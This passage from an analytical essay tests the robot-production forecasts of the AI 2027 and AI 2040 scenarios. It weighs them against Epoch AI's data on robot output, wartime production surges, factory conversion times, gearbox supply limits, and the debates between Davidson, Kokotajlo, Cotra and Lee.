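| Ten times as much learned per robot, same curve | 10 billion | 2.3 years |
| Curve twice as steep | 1.1 billion | 2.4 years |

In this example, who is right hardly affects the date, but it considerably affects how much the AI must build before its factories become that fast.

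Davidson objected that a steeper curve would require a superintelligence's learning advantage over humans to keep growing. If it began by learning ten times as much per robot as humans, it would end up learning over a thousand times as much, and he saw no reason why it should. Kokotajlo asked him whether mediocre ten-year-olds making robots with their parents' money would simply need ten times as many attempts to match Tesla. Davidson thought they would get stuck, either never making a working robot or never getting the price down. Kokotajlo replied that if children hit a ceiling, the gap between them and adults becomes extreme, and that human engineers might hit one too. He added that modern engineers can build a working rope bridge at the first attempt, whereas ancient builders might have needed a thousand failures.

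This partly persuaded Davidson. He accepted that a superintelligence might learn better ways of learning, as people did when they discovered the scientific method, and that the advantage could reach 10,000 to one. It might come as one large jump or look more like a steeper curve. Kokotajlo concluded from this that the build-up could go significantly faster than the note implied, and asked Davidson to put dates on the time axis of the note's main graph.

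Kokotajlo had suggested comparing car companies. It would support Davidson if a better company's costs start lower but fall by the same percentage with each doubling of output, and Kokotajlo if they fall by a bigger percentage. Davidson expected these percentages to differ for a while and then converge over several factors of ten in output, so a few years of data would not settle the question. The clearest test would be a factory that switched from human to AI engineers and recorded its costs while output grew at least a hundredfold.

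### Energy, ore and comparisons with living things

Another commenter, probably Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team (a later comment calls him Thomas), thought Forethought was "systematically too slow" and underrated superintelligence. He asked why the breeding speed of animals should be an upper bound, when a superintelligence could probably design something better. Davidson agreed that he had been wrong to call it an upper bound, but he didn't accept it as a lower bound either, because a fruit fly can copy itself without being able to make everything else an economy needs.

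One reader objected that if solar panels power the factories, each panel must first collect enough energy to make another. The reader put this at one to four years, depending on the type of panel, and about half a year for a wind turbine, not counting batteries. If these figures are right, AI 2027's one-year doubling time is about the fastest that current panels allow. Another reader replied that these limits come from current technology, not physics, since some plants copy themselves within days, and that superhuman AIs might make fusion work. That reply is fair for the long run, but in the first years the robots would have to use the panels people already make or burn fossil fuels.

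A third reader made a more general estimate from energy use. Making a kilogram of machinery takes about 100 megajoules, and machines work at about 1 to 10 watts per kilogram. Dividing the energy by the power gives a doubling time of about four months at 10 watts per kilogram and over three years at 1 watt. The reader concluded that a factory system could double in several months to a year, which requires more than about 3 watts per kilogram.

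On this account, animals grow fast mainly because they eat. Their food contains the compounds they need, so each kilogram they grow takes only about one megajoule. A machine that starts from rock has to break the rock down first. Davidson answered that duckweed, a floating plant, makes its own food from sunlight and still doubles within days. The reader replied that duckweed has almost no roots or stems to maintain and takes its carbon from the air and its minerals from water. A large fall in the energy needed to make panels or refine ore would be better evidence than any plant or insect that an economy made of metal could double in weeks.

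Another objection is that mines often take over a decade to open. One critic estimated that the last steps alone take about 1.8 years for permits and construction planning and 2.6 years for building. Davidson replied that a three-year wait does not mean a three-year doubling time. An economy that doubles every year could build eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the last, at modest cost, because mines need much less equipment than the rest of industry. But someone would have to order the mines three years in advance. In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 at the earliest, so mines ordered then that took three years would open after the race ending is over.

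### From a working prototype to 100 million robots

Even some people who reject AI 2027's timeline support its doubling time. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, recorded soon after the scenario came out, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expected AGI in 2045 or later, but they also expected the economy to double every year or two once it came. Besiroglu compared the idea of an intelligence explosion to calling the industrial revolution a horsepower explosion. If growth depends on many things improving together, industry would already have changed by the time superintelligence arrived, and there would be no sudden conversion of factories.

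According to *AI Industrial Takeoff*, most economists expect much slower growth, a few percentage points at best. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk, includes one of the more specific reasons to expect slow growth in the physical economy. In it, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, debate when AI systems could keep themselves running and growing if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

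Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to "100 million or a billion" cheap, repairable robots. He bases this on experience with simpler machines such as Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. When he wrote about them six years before the conversation, they seemed to work well and to be about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots are not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but he suspects the cost of making them reliable and of paying people to maintain them.

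Cotra replied that building humanoid robots may be less of a problem than controlling them. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands a year, and she thinks these are not very useful mainly because nothing can control them well enough. She asked whether Lee would extrapolate the trend if production clearly doubled every year. He said he would for manufacturing and cost, but not for reliability.

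If production started at 10,000 robots a year and doubled annually, the total would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth. That is within Lee's range. Lee and Cotra therefore disagree less about the growth rate than about whether growth has already started, and Cotra's ten years must rely on faster doubling, fewer robots, or a different technology. She takes the last possibility seriously, and imagines superintelligent systems developing tiny self-copying machines in laboratories.

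AI 2027 is much faster than either calculation because it starts by converting car factories. If production began at a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and doubled every year, the total would reach 100 million in late 2031 and a billion in late 2034, or about four and seven years after superintelligence. Lee's comparisons can't show how fast car factories could be converted, because Starship had no car industry to convert and no government that wanted its robots at any price.

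His point about repairs is stronger. He imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow wears out. If factories made a million of these robots a month, only about 230,000 would be working at a time, but if each lasted three years, the number working would eventually reach 36 million. AI 2027 does not give a lifespan for its robots.

Lee readily accepts one part of the scenario. He thinks AI could run a society by giving instructions to people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he doubts people would put up with it. Cotra thinks thousands of people might be enough if robots did most of the work. Lee thinks it would take more, because there are many mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces where a machine can do 99% of a job but a person has to be there for the rest.

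Lee also doubts that AIs would know enough to run the machines. He thinks that if every worker in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on the workers' unwritten knowledge because it is profitable, and that AI will also get better at working things out by trial and error.

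Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch over the next two or three years. Lee would track the number, cost and repairability of humanoid robots, and says a rapid rise in their number would show he was wrong even if they were not very good. Cotra would track how robotic hands are improving and how many people AI still depends on, which she guesses is tens of millions today. Neither test fits AI 2027 exactly, because the million robots a month it forecasts include vehicles and immobile factory machines. Lee expects specialised machines like these to spread while people keep doing the last few percent of the work.

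### An objection from the factory floor

A similar argument came up in 2026 in the comments on AI 2040: Plan A, the AI Futures Project's next scenario. One reader asked whether the build-up depended on robots that could reliably build and run power plants, mines and chip factories, and on years without shortages of electricity or chips. The reply, apparently from Kokotajlo, was that these requirements limit growth, but not enough to prevent the rates in the scenario, and that anyone who believes companies are close to automating AI research should also think they are probably close to having such robots.

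A commenter who had spent a lot of time in industrial environments thought autonomous factories that build more factories were very unlikely. Factories contain so many different problems, the commenter wrote, that general human intelligence is often not enough, and even basic tasks need specialists. Folding sheet metal, for example, is "brutally difficult" for machine learning. The commenter added that permits, materials and logistics would take years even in an extremely aggressive case, and that a robotics company founded at the time of the comment might reach maturity around 2040.

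Some of the commenter's evidence is weak. The commenter compared SpaceX, founded in 2002 and only now reaching the stock market, with software companies that became household names years earlier. But the date a company goes public is a poor measure of how fast it built rockets, and the other example, Uber, is mostly a software company.

The sheet-metal example is better, because metal springs back a little after bending, by an amount that depends on the alloy, the thickness and even the batch, and experienced workers learn to compensate. The scenario's AI coaching could work well if the skill is knowing what to do, but less well if it depends on the feel of the material. The disagreement would be much easier to judge if an AI company tried to switch an ordinary factory to a new product using AI instructions and inexperienced workers. If that took weeks instead of the months specialists normally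 need, the objection would be much weaker.

### Whether people would let it happen

AI 2027 assumes that governments waive their rules and that the robot economy reinvests its output in growth. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander defends the first assumption with an example. If full automation means 50% growth a year and a half-hearted version means 25%, a country that delays for more than a year or so while China goes ahead is committing "slow-motion national suicide". At these rates, the faster economy would be 20% larger than the slower one after a year and about 70% larger after three. This is a strong reason to hurry, but governments are often slow to accept large costs, especially when the danger is still a forecast. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, a 2026 podcast with Binder, discusses why competition makes it hard for any country to hold back, and puts growth at roughly one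 doubling a year even under heavy regulation. The first sign that governments will waive their rules would be one of them opening a real zone for AI-run factories and suspending planning rules there.

Low reinvestment could slow growth more than regulation does. Davidson's estimate, like Binder's, assumes that the economy reinvests all its output, as he told the commenter who thought the note's forecast was too slow. Today people consume about 80% of output and invest about 20%. At that rate, robots would take five times as long to double, for example five years instead of one.

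A robot economy in a special zone would not need to feed or entertain anyone, so it could reinvest far more than a country does. But many of the new robots in AI 2027 are weapons, which don't build factories. If half the output went to weapons, growth would slow about as much as it does in Binder's calculation when half goes to people.

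## Robot output and the authors' revised dates by late 2026

AI 2027 places its factory conversions in 2028, so nobody can check them yet. By late 2026, there was better evidence on how quickly ordinary companies can multiply their robot output, and the scenario's authors had published a later date for superintelligence. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière of Epoch AI published the fullest study of robot output in April 2026.

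They supposed that robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, making demand nearly unlimited, and asked how fast production could rise to meet it. They assumed that ordinary engineers, managers and workers would run everything, and mostly left out robots that build robots. Their estimate gives AI 2027 a baseline speed that superintelligent managers would have to improve on.

### Five kinds of robot

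The researchers estimated 2025 production for five kinds of robot and fitted a doubling time to the years 2022 to 2025. The table's last column converts that doubling time into a yearly growth factor.

| Kind | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Output multiplies each year by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months | 4.0 |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months | 2.3 |
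| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months | 1.1 |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 42 months | 1.2 |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months | 1.3 |

The humanoid trend is the fastest but the least reliable. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far want humanoids for research or marketing. Quadrupeds are a better guide because companies already use them for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese makers have cut quadruped prices by over 90% relative to the American company Boston Dynamics, and the cheapest models cost about $1,600.

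Together, the five kinds come to about four million machines a month, four times AI 2027's figure of one million, but most are robot vacuum cleaners and drones. According to Shenzhen Government Online, the Chinese province of Guangdong alone made about 12.84 million service robots in the first ten months of 2025, which is well over a million robots a month by a loose definition. Humanoids, quadrupeds and arms come to only about 56,000 a month, and AI 2027's figure is 18 times that.

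If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach a million a month in the spring of 2030, even without superintelligence. Epoch AI expects the doubling time to lengthen to about nine months by the end of 2027, when output would be about 200,000 a year. At that pace, output would reach a million a month in mid-2032.

The study also extrapolates current trends to 2031, projecting about 75 million humanoids, 24 million quadrupeds, 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots. These must be running totals rather than yearly output, because only about 70 million drones would be made in 2031 if output doubled every 33 months.

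### Faster growth and faster conversion

Epoch AI compared yearly growth factors before and after six sudden jumps in demand, four from the Second World War and two from the war in Ukraine. The table adds a column for how much faster output doubled after each one.

| Case | Growth factor before | Growth factor after | Increase in the factor | Increase in doubling speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 times | 4.6 times |
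| US tanks | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 times | 1.6 times |
| Soviet tanks | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 times | 2.3 times |
| US synthetic rubber | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 times | no growth before |
| World output of small piloted drones | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 times | 2.7 times |
| US and EU artillery shells | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 times | no growth before |

The researchers took a range of 1.4 to 2.2 from the cases they considered most comparable. The range leaves out drones and rubber, an industry that America built from almost nothing in four years. The drone figure is surprisingly low, since Ukraine's workshops went from making almost no drones to over two million a year, but it probably includes other countries' drones, which would hide most of that increase. Applying the range to current trends gives doubling times of 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for arms, wheeled robots and drones.

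It is tempting to set the 2.2 against AI 2027's fivefold speed-up and conclude that the scenario is more than twice too fast. But the two factors apply to different quantities. Epoch AI's factor multiplies how much output grows in a year, while the scenario's divides the time that a change takes. If output grows by a factor of m each year and the process then runs s times faster, the new yearly factor is

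mˢ

Wartime aircraft output rose tenfold in about 30 months, or about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying that factor by five gives about 12.5-fold growth a year, while fitting five years of growth into one gives 2.5⁵, or about 100-fold. The table shows the same difference on a smaller scale for American fighter production, whose annual growth factor rose only 2.2 times while its doubling time fell from about three years to eight months.

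The baselines also differ, since Epoch AI measures how much a war speeds up industry compared with peacetime, and AI 2027 measures how much a superintelligence would speed it up compared with a war. The two figures are therefore compatible and could be combined. A quadruped industry that doubled every 5 to 8 months after a shock would double every 4 to 7 weeks under AI management, provided that everything in the process could go five times faster.

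Conversion also happens only once for each plant. Refitting a car factory in two months instead of ten brings its first robot forward by eight months, but it doesn't make output grow faster afterwards. Further growth depends on new plants and on suppliers, and the scenario describes the speed of that growth with its doubling time. A fast conversion could therefore be followed by slow growth.

### How long the factories take

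A new factory in China usually takes ten to twelve months to build, but can take as little as six to nine. Tesla's Shanghai plant produced trial cars eight months after construction began. A similar project takes two years or more in most Western countries, so Epoch AI sees refitting car plants as most useful there. A full refit in the US takes six to ten months. Epoch AI cites Ford's Louisville plant, which it says switched from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

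This evidence favors AI 2027. In the slowdown ending, four or five months pass between the announcement of the special economic zones and production of a million robots a month. Refitting the plants in that time would be only about 1.2 to 2.5 times faster than American companies manage now, and a fivefold speed-up would cut the refit to between five and nine weeks. The Louisville plant still made cars after its refit, though, with many of the same presses and paint shops, so a switch to robots would take more work.

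Epoch AI also offers some support for the scenario's assumption that a car plant could make as many robots as cars. The American company Agility Robotics aims to make 10,000 robots a year at RoboFab, its 70,000-square-foot humanoid factory. Epoch assumed it would reach 60% of that, or about 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year, compared with about 0.1 vehicles per square foot at car factories. At RoboFab's assumed rate, making a million humanoids a month would take about 133 million square feet, a quarter more than all American car assembly uses.

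However, RoboFab now makes only about 150 to 500 robots a year, so its actual density is 12 to 40 times lower than the density used in the calculation. Most of that gap may be due to a lack of orders rather than the machinery. The one-for-one ratio is based on a company's target until some factory runs at full speed.

Labour looks like a smaller obstacle. The study estimates that producing 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the plants. Even the high end is far fewer than the 939,000 people who worked in the American airframe industry in 1943. Most of the jobs would not need advanced skills, and companies could train people while the plants were being built. AI coaching would therefore speed up a step that was not limiting production.

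### The gearbox shortage

The supply of parts is a tighter limit. Epoch AI estimated how many humanoids could be built with the world's entire current supply of each main component. The last column shows how much that supply would have to grow to make 12 million humanoids a year possible, or a million a month.

| Component | Humanoids a year from today's supply | Growth needed for 12 million |
|---|---|---|
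| Planetary gearboxes (thighs and other load-bearing joints) | 500,000 | 24 times |
| Cycloidal gearboxes (often elbows) | 500,000 | 24 times |
| Strain wave gears (wrists and fingers) | 1,000,000 | 12 times |
| Torque sensors and precise position sensors | 1,250,000 | 10 times |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 8 times |
| Lead screws and ball screws | 2,500,000 | 5 times |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 3 times |
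| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 3 times |

The limit in each row would hold only if all other buyers gave up their share, so the true limits are lower. But public data on these parts is scarce, and the researchers think they have probably underestimated production of every part listed below the gears. Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring would not limit robot output. A million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the cameras the world already makes.

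The counts assume a fairly simple robot with 6 planetary and 4 cycloidal gearboxes and no very dexterous hands. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand. If most companies copied it, each robot could need at least three times as many gearboxes, and today's supply would cover only about 170,000 humanoids a year. AI 2027's robots match or exceed human dexterity in most types of movement, so they would probably be closer to Optimus. Better software could somewhat reduce the need for such complex hands, since the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers.

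Gearboxes are easier to make than chips. Their tolerances are in micrometres instead of nanometres, they don't need clean rooms, and Chinese companies are investing heavily and accepting lower margins than the established Japanese makers. Epoch AI thinks supply could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 after a demand shock. AI 2027 requires about 24-fold growth if most of its robots are humanoids, and American factories might have to achieve it without Chinese suppliers, since the US and China are in an arms race in the scenario.

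The study's example starts with a demand shock at the end of 2027, when superintelligence arrives in AI 2027's race ending. Building capacity takes up much of 2028. Epoch AI considers 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck, especially with gearboxes. For quadrupeds the central estimate is 8 to 15 million a year, and for drones 100 to 200 million seems achievable. An estimate based only on growth during past shocks had given 10 to 30 million humanoids, so accounting for limits on factories and parts lowers the figure considerably.

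In the race ending, production reaches 12 million robots a year by the end of 2028, one year after the same starting point instead of three. If most of the robots were humanoids, superintelligence would have to cut the time at least threefold, the factor Alexander gave in the Patel interview. The slowdown ending takes four or five months from the announcement of the zones, which would require a seven- to ninefold cut. A fivefold speed-up would give about seven months. This agrees well with the wartime aircraft record, which also fits the race ending much better than the slowdown ending.

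### How many robots companies have made

AI 2027 assumes that by 2027 Tesla and other companies have made large fleets of robots. Companies were making ordinary industrial robots in large numbers long before the scenario came out. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted about 542,000 new installations worldwide in 2024, more than half of them in China and about 34,000 in the US. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is similar, at 570,000 arms.

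Chinese official figures are higher. Shenzhen Government Online reports that Guangdong produced about 260,200 industrial robots in the first ten months of 2025, more than 40% of the national total. That implies national output of up to 650,000 in ten months, more than Epoch AI's estimate for the whole world in twelve. The Chinese category is probably broader. Either way, the growth in industrial robots is mainly in China, whereas the slowdown ending of AI 2027 starts from American car plants.

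The gap is wider for humanoids. Fortune (2026) puts China's share of the world's humanoids at 85%. If that share applies to the 16,000 made in 2025, companies outside China made about 2,400. Early in 2025, Elon Musk said Tesla aimed to make about 5,000 Optimus robots that year. Even if Tesla had made all 2,400, it would have reached less than half of that target.

Chinese companies were still expanding in 2026. UBTECH, a Shenzhen humanoid maker, signed an agreement with Siemens in March to help raise its capacity to 10,000 humanoids that year, according to Shenzhen Daily's *UBTECH, Siemens forge strategic partnership to scale robot production* (2026). The figure is a capacity target rather than a production count, but it would equal more than 60% of world humanoid output in 2025.

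If output reaches Epoch AI's projected 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, the world will have made roughly 200,000 humanoids by then. AI 2027's factories would make that many robots in six days. If China's share stays the same, about 30,000 of those 200,000 humanoids would come from elsewhere. The scenario's premise therefore looks reasonable for China but doubtful for Tesla, unless its "large fleets" include vehicles. A company that converts a car factory needs a proven design and suppliers who can make the parts, and both are much easier to find in China.

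Chinese makers report thousands of orders from government and private buyers, for work such as sorting parcels. But some experts told Fortune that demand lags behind the capacity to build humanoids. If so, the spare capacity would help AI 2027's timetable, because if better AI suddenly made the robots useful, factories could raise output at once without waiting months for new buildings. Cotra's view that humanoids lack good control more than good bodies would also explain the weak demand and idle factories.

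The closest real counterpart to the scenario's conversion is at Tesla. In January 2026, Musk told investors that the company would stop making its Model S and Model X and use their space in Fremont, California, to make Optimus, with a long-term goal of a million robots a year. Tesla had put the capacity of those car lines at about 100,000 a year, so the goal amounts to ten robots for each car. AI 2027 assumes only one. It estimates that converting a tenth of the American car industry might yield 100,000 robots a month, the first step towards its million. Musk's forecasts for Optimus have been too optimistic before, so his goal is weak evidence. The time from the last car to the first thousand working robots would be much better evidence, because it would show how long such a conversion takes under human managers.

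### A bank's forecast

Financial analysts expect far fewer robots than AI 2027 does. Bank of America has forecast about 1.2 million humanoids a year by 2030, or 100,000 a month, which is a tenth of the rate AI 2027 projects for 2028. Growth from 16,000 in 2025 to that level implies a doubling time of just under ten months, slower than the recent trend. At that pace, output would reach a million a month around the beginning of 2033.

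The bank's reasoning is also different. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* that its analysts expect demographics to drive demand, with about three billion humanoids in use by 2060. If AI 2027's output of a million robots a month at the end of 2028 doubled every year, factories would have built three billion robots by mid-2036.

A forecast based on ageing populations assumes that AI improves gradually and companies buy robots as they need them. It can't show what would happen after a jump in AI ability, so the 24-year difference mostly reflects different assumptions about AI. The forecast is more useful as an estimate of robot production without the jump. On that estimate, a superintelligence arriving in 2030 would have to raise humanoid output tenfold to reach a million a month, compared with 750-fold for one arriving in 2025.

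### The authors' later dates

The AI Futures Project published its next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the content of AI 2027, wrote it with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. Alexander wrote less of it than he had of AI 2027, and says in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten that they left him off the author list partly so that he could discuss it more freely.

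Plan A, in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the US and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that researchers have time to make it safe. Without such an agreement, *AI 2040* puts superintelligence in 2030, about two to three years later than the December 2027 or April 2028 arrival in AI 2027. Six people wrote the story together, so a single author's median may differ from its 2030 date.

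Alexander credits AI 2027 with predicting that coding agents would rise and quickly take over in early 2026, but this success is irrelevant to the robot forecast.

AI 2027 puts the superhuman coder in March 2027 and projects a million robots a month 15 months later in the slowdown ending and 21 months later in the race ending. The results below come from adding those gaps to later dates for the superhuman coder and are not the authors' forecast.

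| Superhuman coder arrives | A million robots a month after 15 months | A million robots a month after 21 months |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 (AI 2027) | mid-2028 | end of 2028 |
| Mid-2028 | autumn 2029 | spring 2030 |
| Mid-2029 | autumn 2030 | spring 2031 |
| Mid-2030 | autumn 2031 | spring 2032 |

In AI 2027, superintelligence follows the superhuman coder by 9 months in the race ending and 13 months in the slowdown ending. If superintelligence arrived in mid-2030, the coder would arrive between May and September 2029. With the same gaps as in AI 2027, output would reach a million robots a month between August 2030 and June 2031.

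The delay could be longer, because the AI Futures Project expects later steps to take longer if the early ones do. In the race ending, superintelligence arrives 32 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025. The revised date of mid-2030 is 62 months after publication, nearly twice as long. If the twelve months from superintelligence to a million robots a month stretched by the same proportion, they would become about 23, and production would reach that rate in the spring of 2032.

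A superintelligence that arrived later would, however, start with a larger robot industry. If Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time held after 2027, companies would be making about 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Reaching a million a month would then take less than a fourfold increase, and the gearbox makers would already have expanded. A superintelligence that arrived in 2030 would therefore reach that rate much more easily than one that arrived in 2027, even if it managed factories no better.

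### Robot figures in AI 2040

In the new scenario, governments limit robot production by treaty. Bayesian Investor's *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), a review on an investor's blog, quotes the main figures. The treaty restricts AI-run industry to special economic zones that all parties can monitor, and caps the growth of robot and computer chip production at "only" fourfold a year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots. Companies want to make more robots than the cap allows, so each permit to make one costs around $200,000.

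Governments in Plan A use the zones to contain growth, whereas those in AI 2027 create them to remove obstacles to it. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that unequal growth would start another arms race. If America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years.

Plan A's cap on robot production, fourfold growth a year, is a doubling time of six months. AI 2027 gave a doubling time of about a year for a robot economy without trade, or about 7.6 months if its acceleration of 1.5 orders of magnitude applies to the whole economy. So even the capped rate is faster than either figure in the authors' earlier scenario. They now expect superintelligence later, but they don't seem to expect factories to expand any more slowly. The comparison isn't exact, because the cap covers robot production and the one-year figure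 covers a whole robot economy, including mines and power plants.

In Epoch AI's table of demand shocks, only American tanks and synthetic rubber grew more than fourfold a year. Output of humanoid robots is growing fourfold a year, but from a tiny base. Sustaining that rate at tens of millions of robots a year would be far beyond anything industry did in the wars the table covers.

The 80 million figure also gives a rough date for reaching a million robots a month. Bayesian Investor's quotation leaves it unclear whether the cap applies to a year's production or to all the robots in the country. If it applies to production, and output had quadrupled every year before 2032, American factories would have made 5 million robots in 2030 and 20 million in 2031, passing a million a month around the start of 2031. If it applies to the total in use, that total would have grown from 5 million to 20 million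 during 2031, which also requires a little over a million new robots a month. Both readings agree with the shifted dates above, although the cap may not have been in force for all of those years.

If AI 2027's race ending continued with output doubling every year from the end of 2028, the two countries together would have built about 260 million robots by the end of 2032, or 130 million each if they shared production equally. If the 80 million is the total in use, America would still have about 60% as many as that under a plan designed to slow everything down.

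The figures for the whole economy are consistent with strict limits on AI and robots. According to Bayesian Investor, American output in the story grows by a little over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039, which doubles it every 14 months. A reader of the announcement pointed out that a footnote's figure for world output growth during the 2030s, "roughly 200x orders of magnitude", can't be right. If the authors meant 200 times, the average doubling time is about 16 months. According to the same footnote, growth would be higher without the limits. Rodriguez and Cox likewise describe an economy that roughly doubles every year, even with the slowdown.

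Bayesian Investor largely supports Plan A but finds its growth rates high. Under the weaker restrictions that governments are likely to adopt, the reviewer expects growth of 30% to 60% a year, a doubling time of about one and a half to two and a half years. The reviewer also thinks $200,000 is a low price for a permit. Binder's $30,000 humanoid, which pays for itself in about six weeks, would save its owner roughly $260,000 a year. The robot and its permit would therefore pay for themselves in under eleven months, and companies would probably bid up the permit price unless wages had already fallen.

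The reviewer does not expect robots to arrive later than the authors do. Without regulation, the reviewer's median date for a large employment shock is 2031, a year before the American cap of 80 million robots, and the reviewer expects political pressure to limit robots even earlier. The reviewer considers the cap the hardest part of the agreement to negotiate, because China would want limits based on how many robots each country already had, the US would object, and both sides would have to agree on what counts as a robot.
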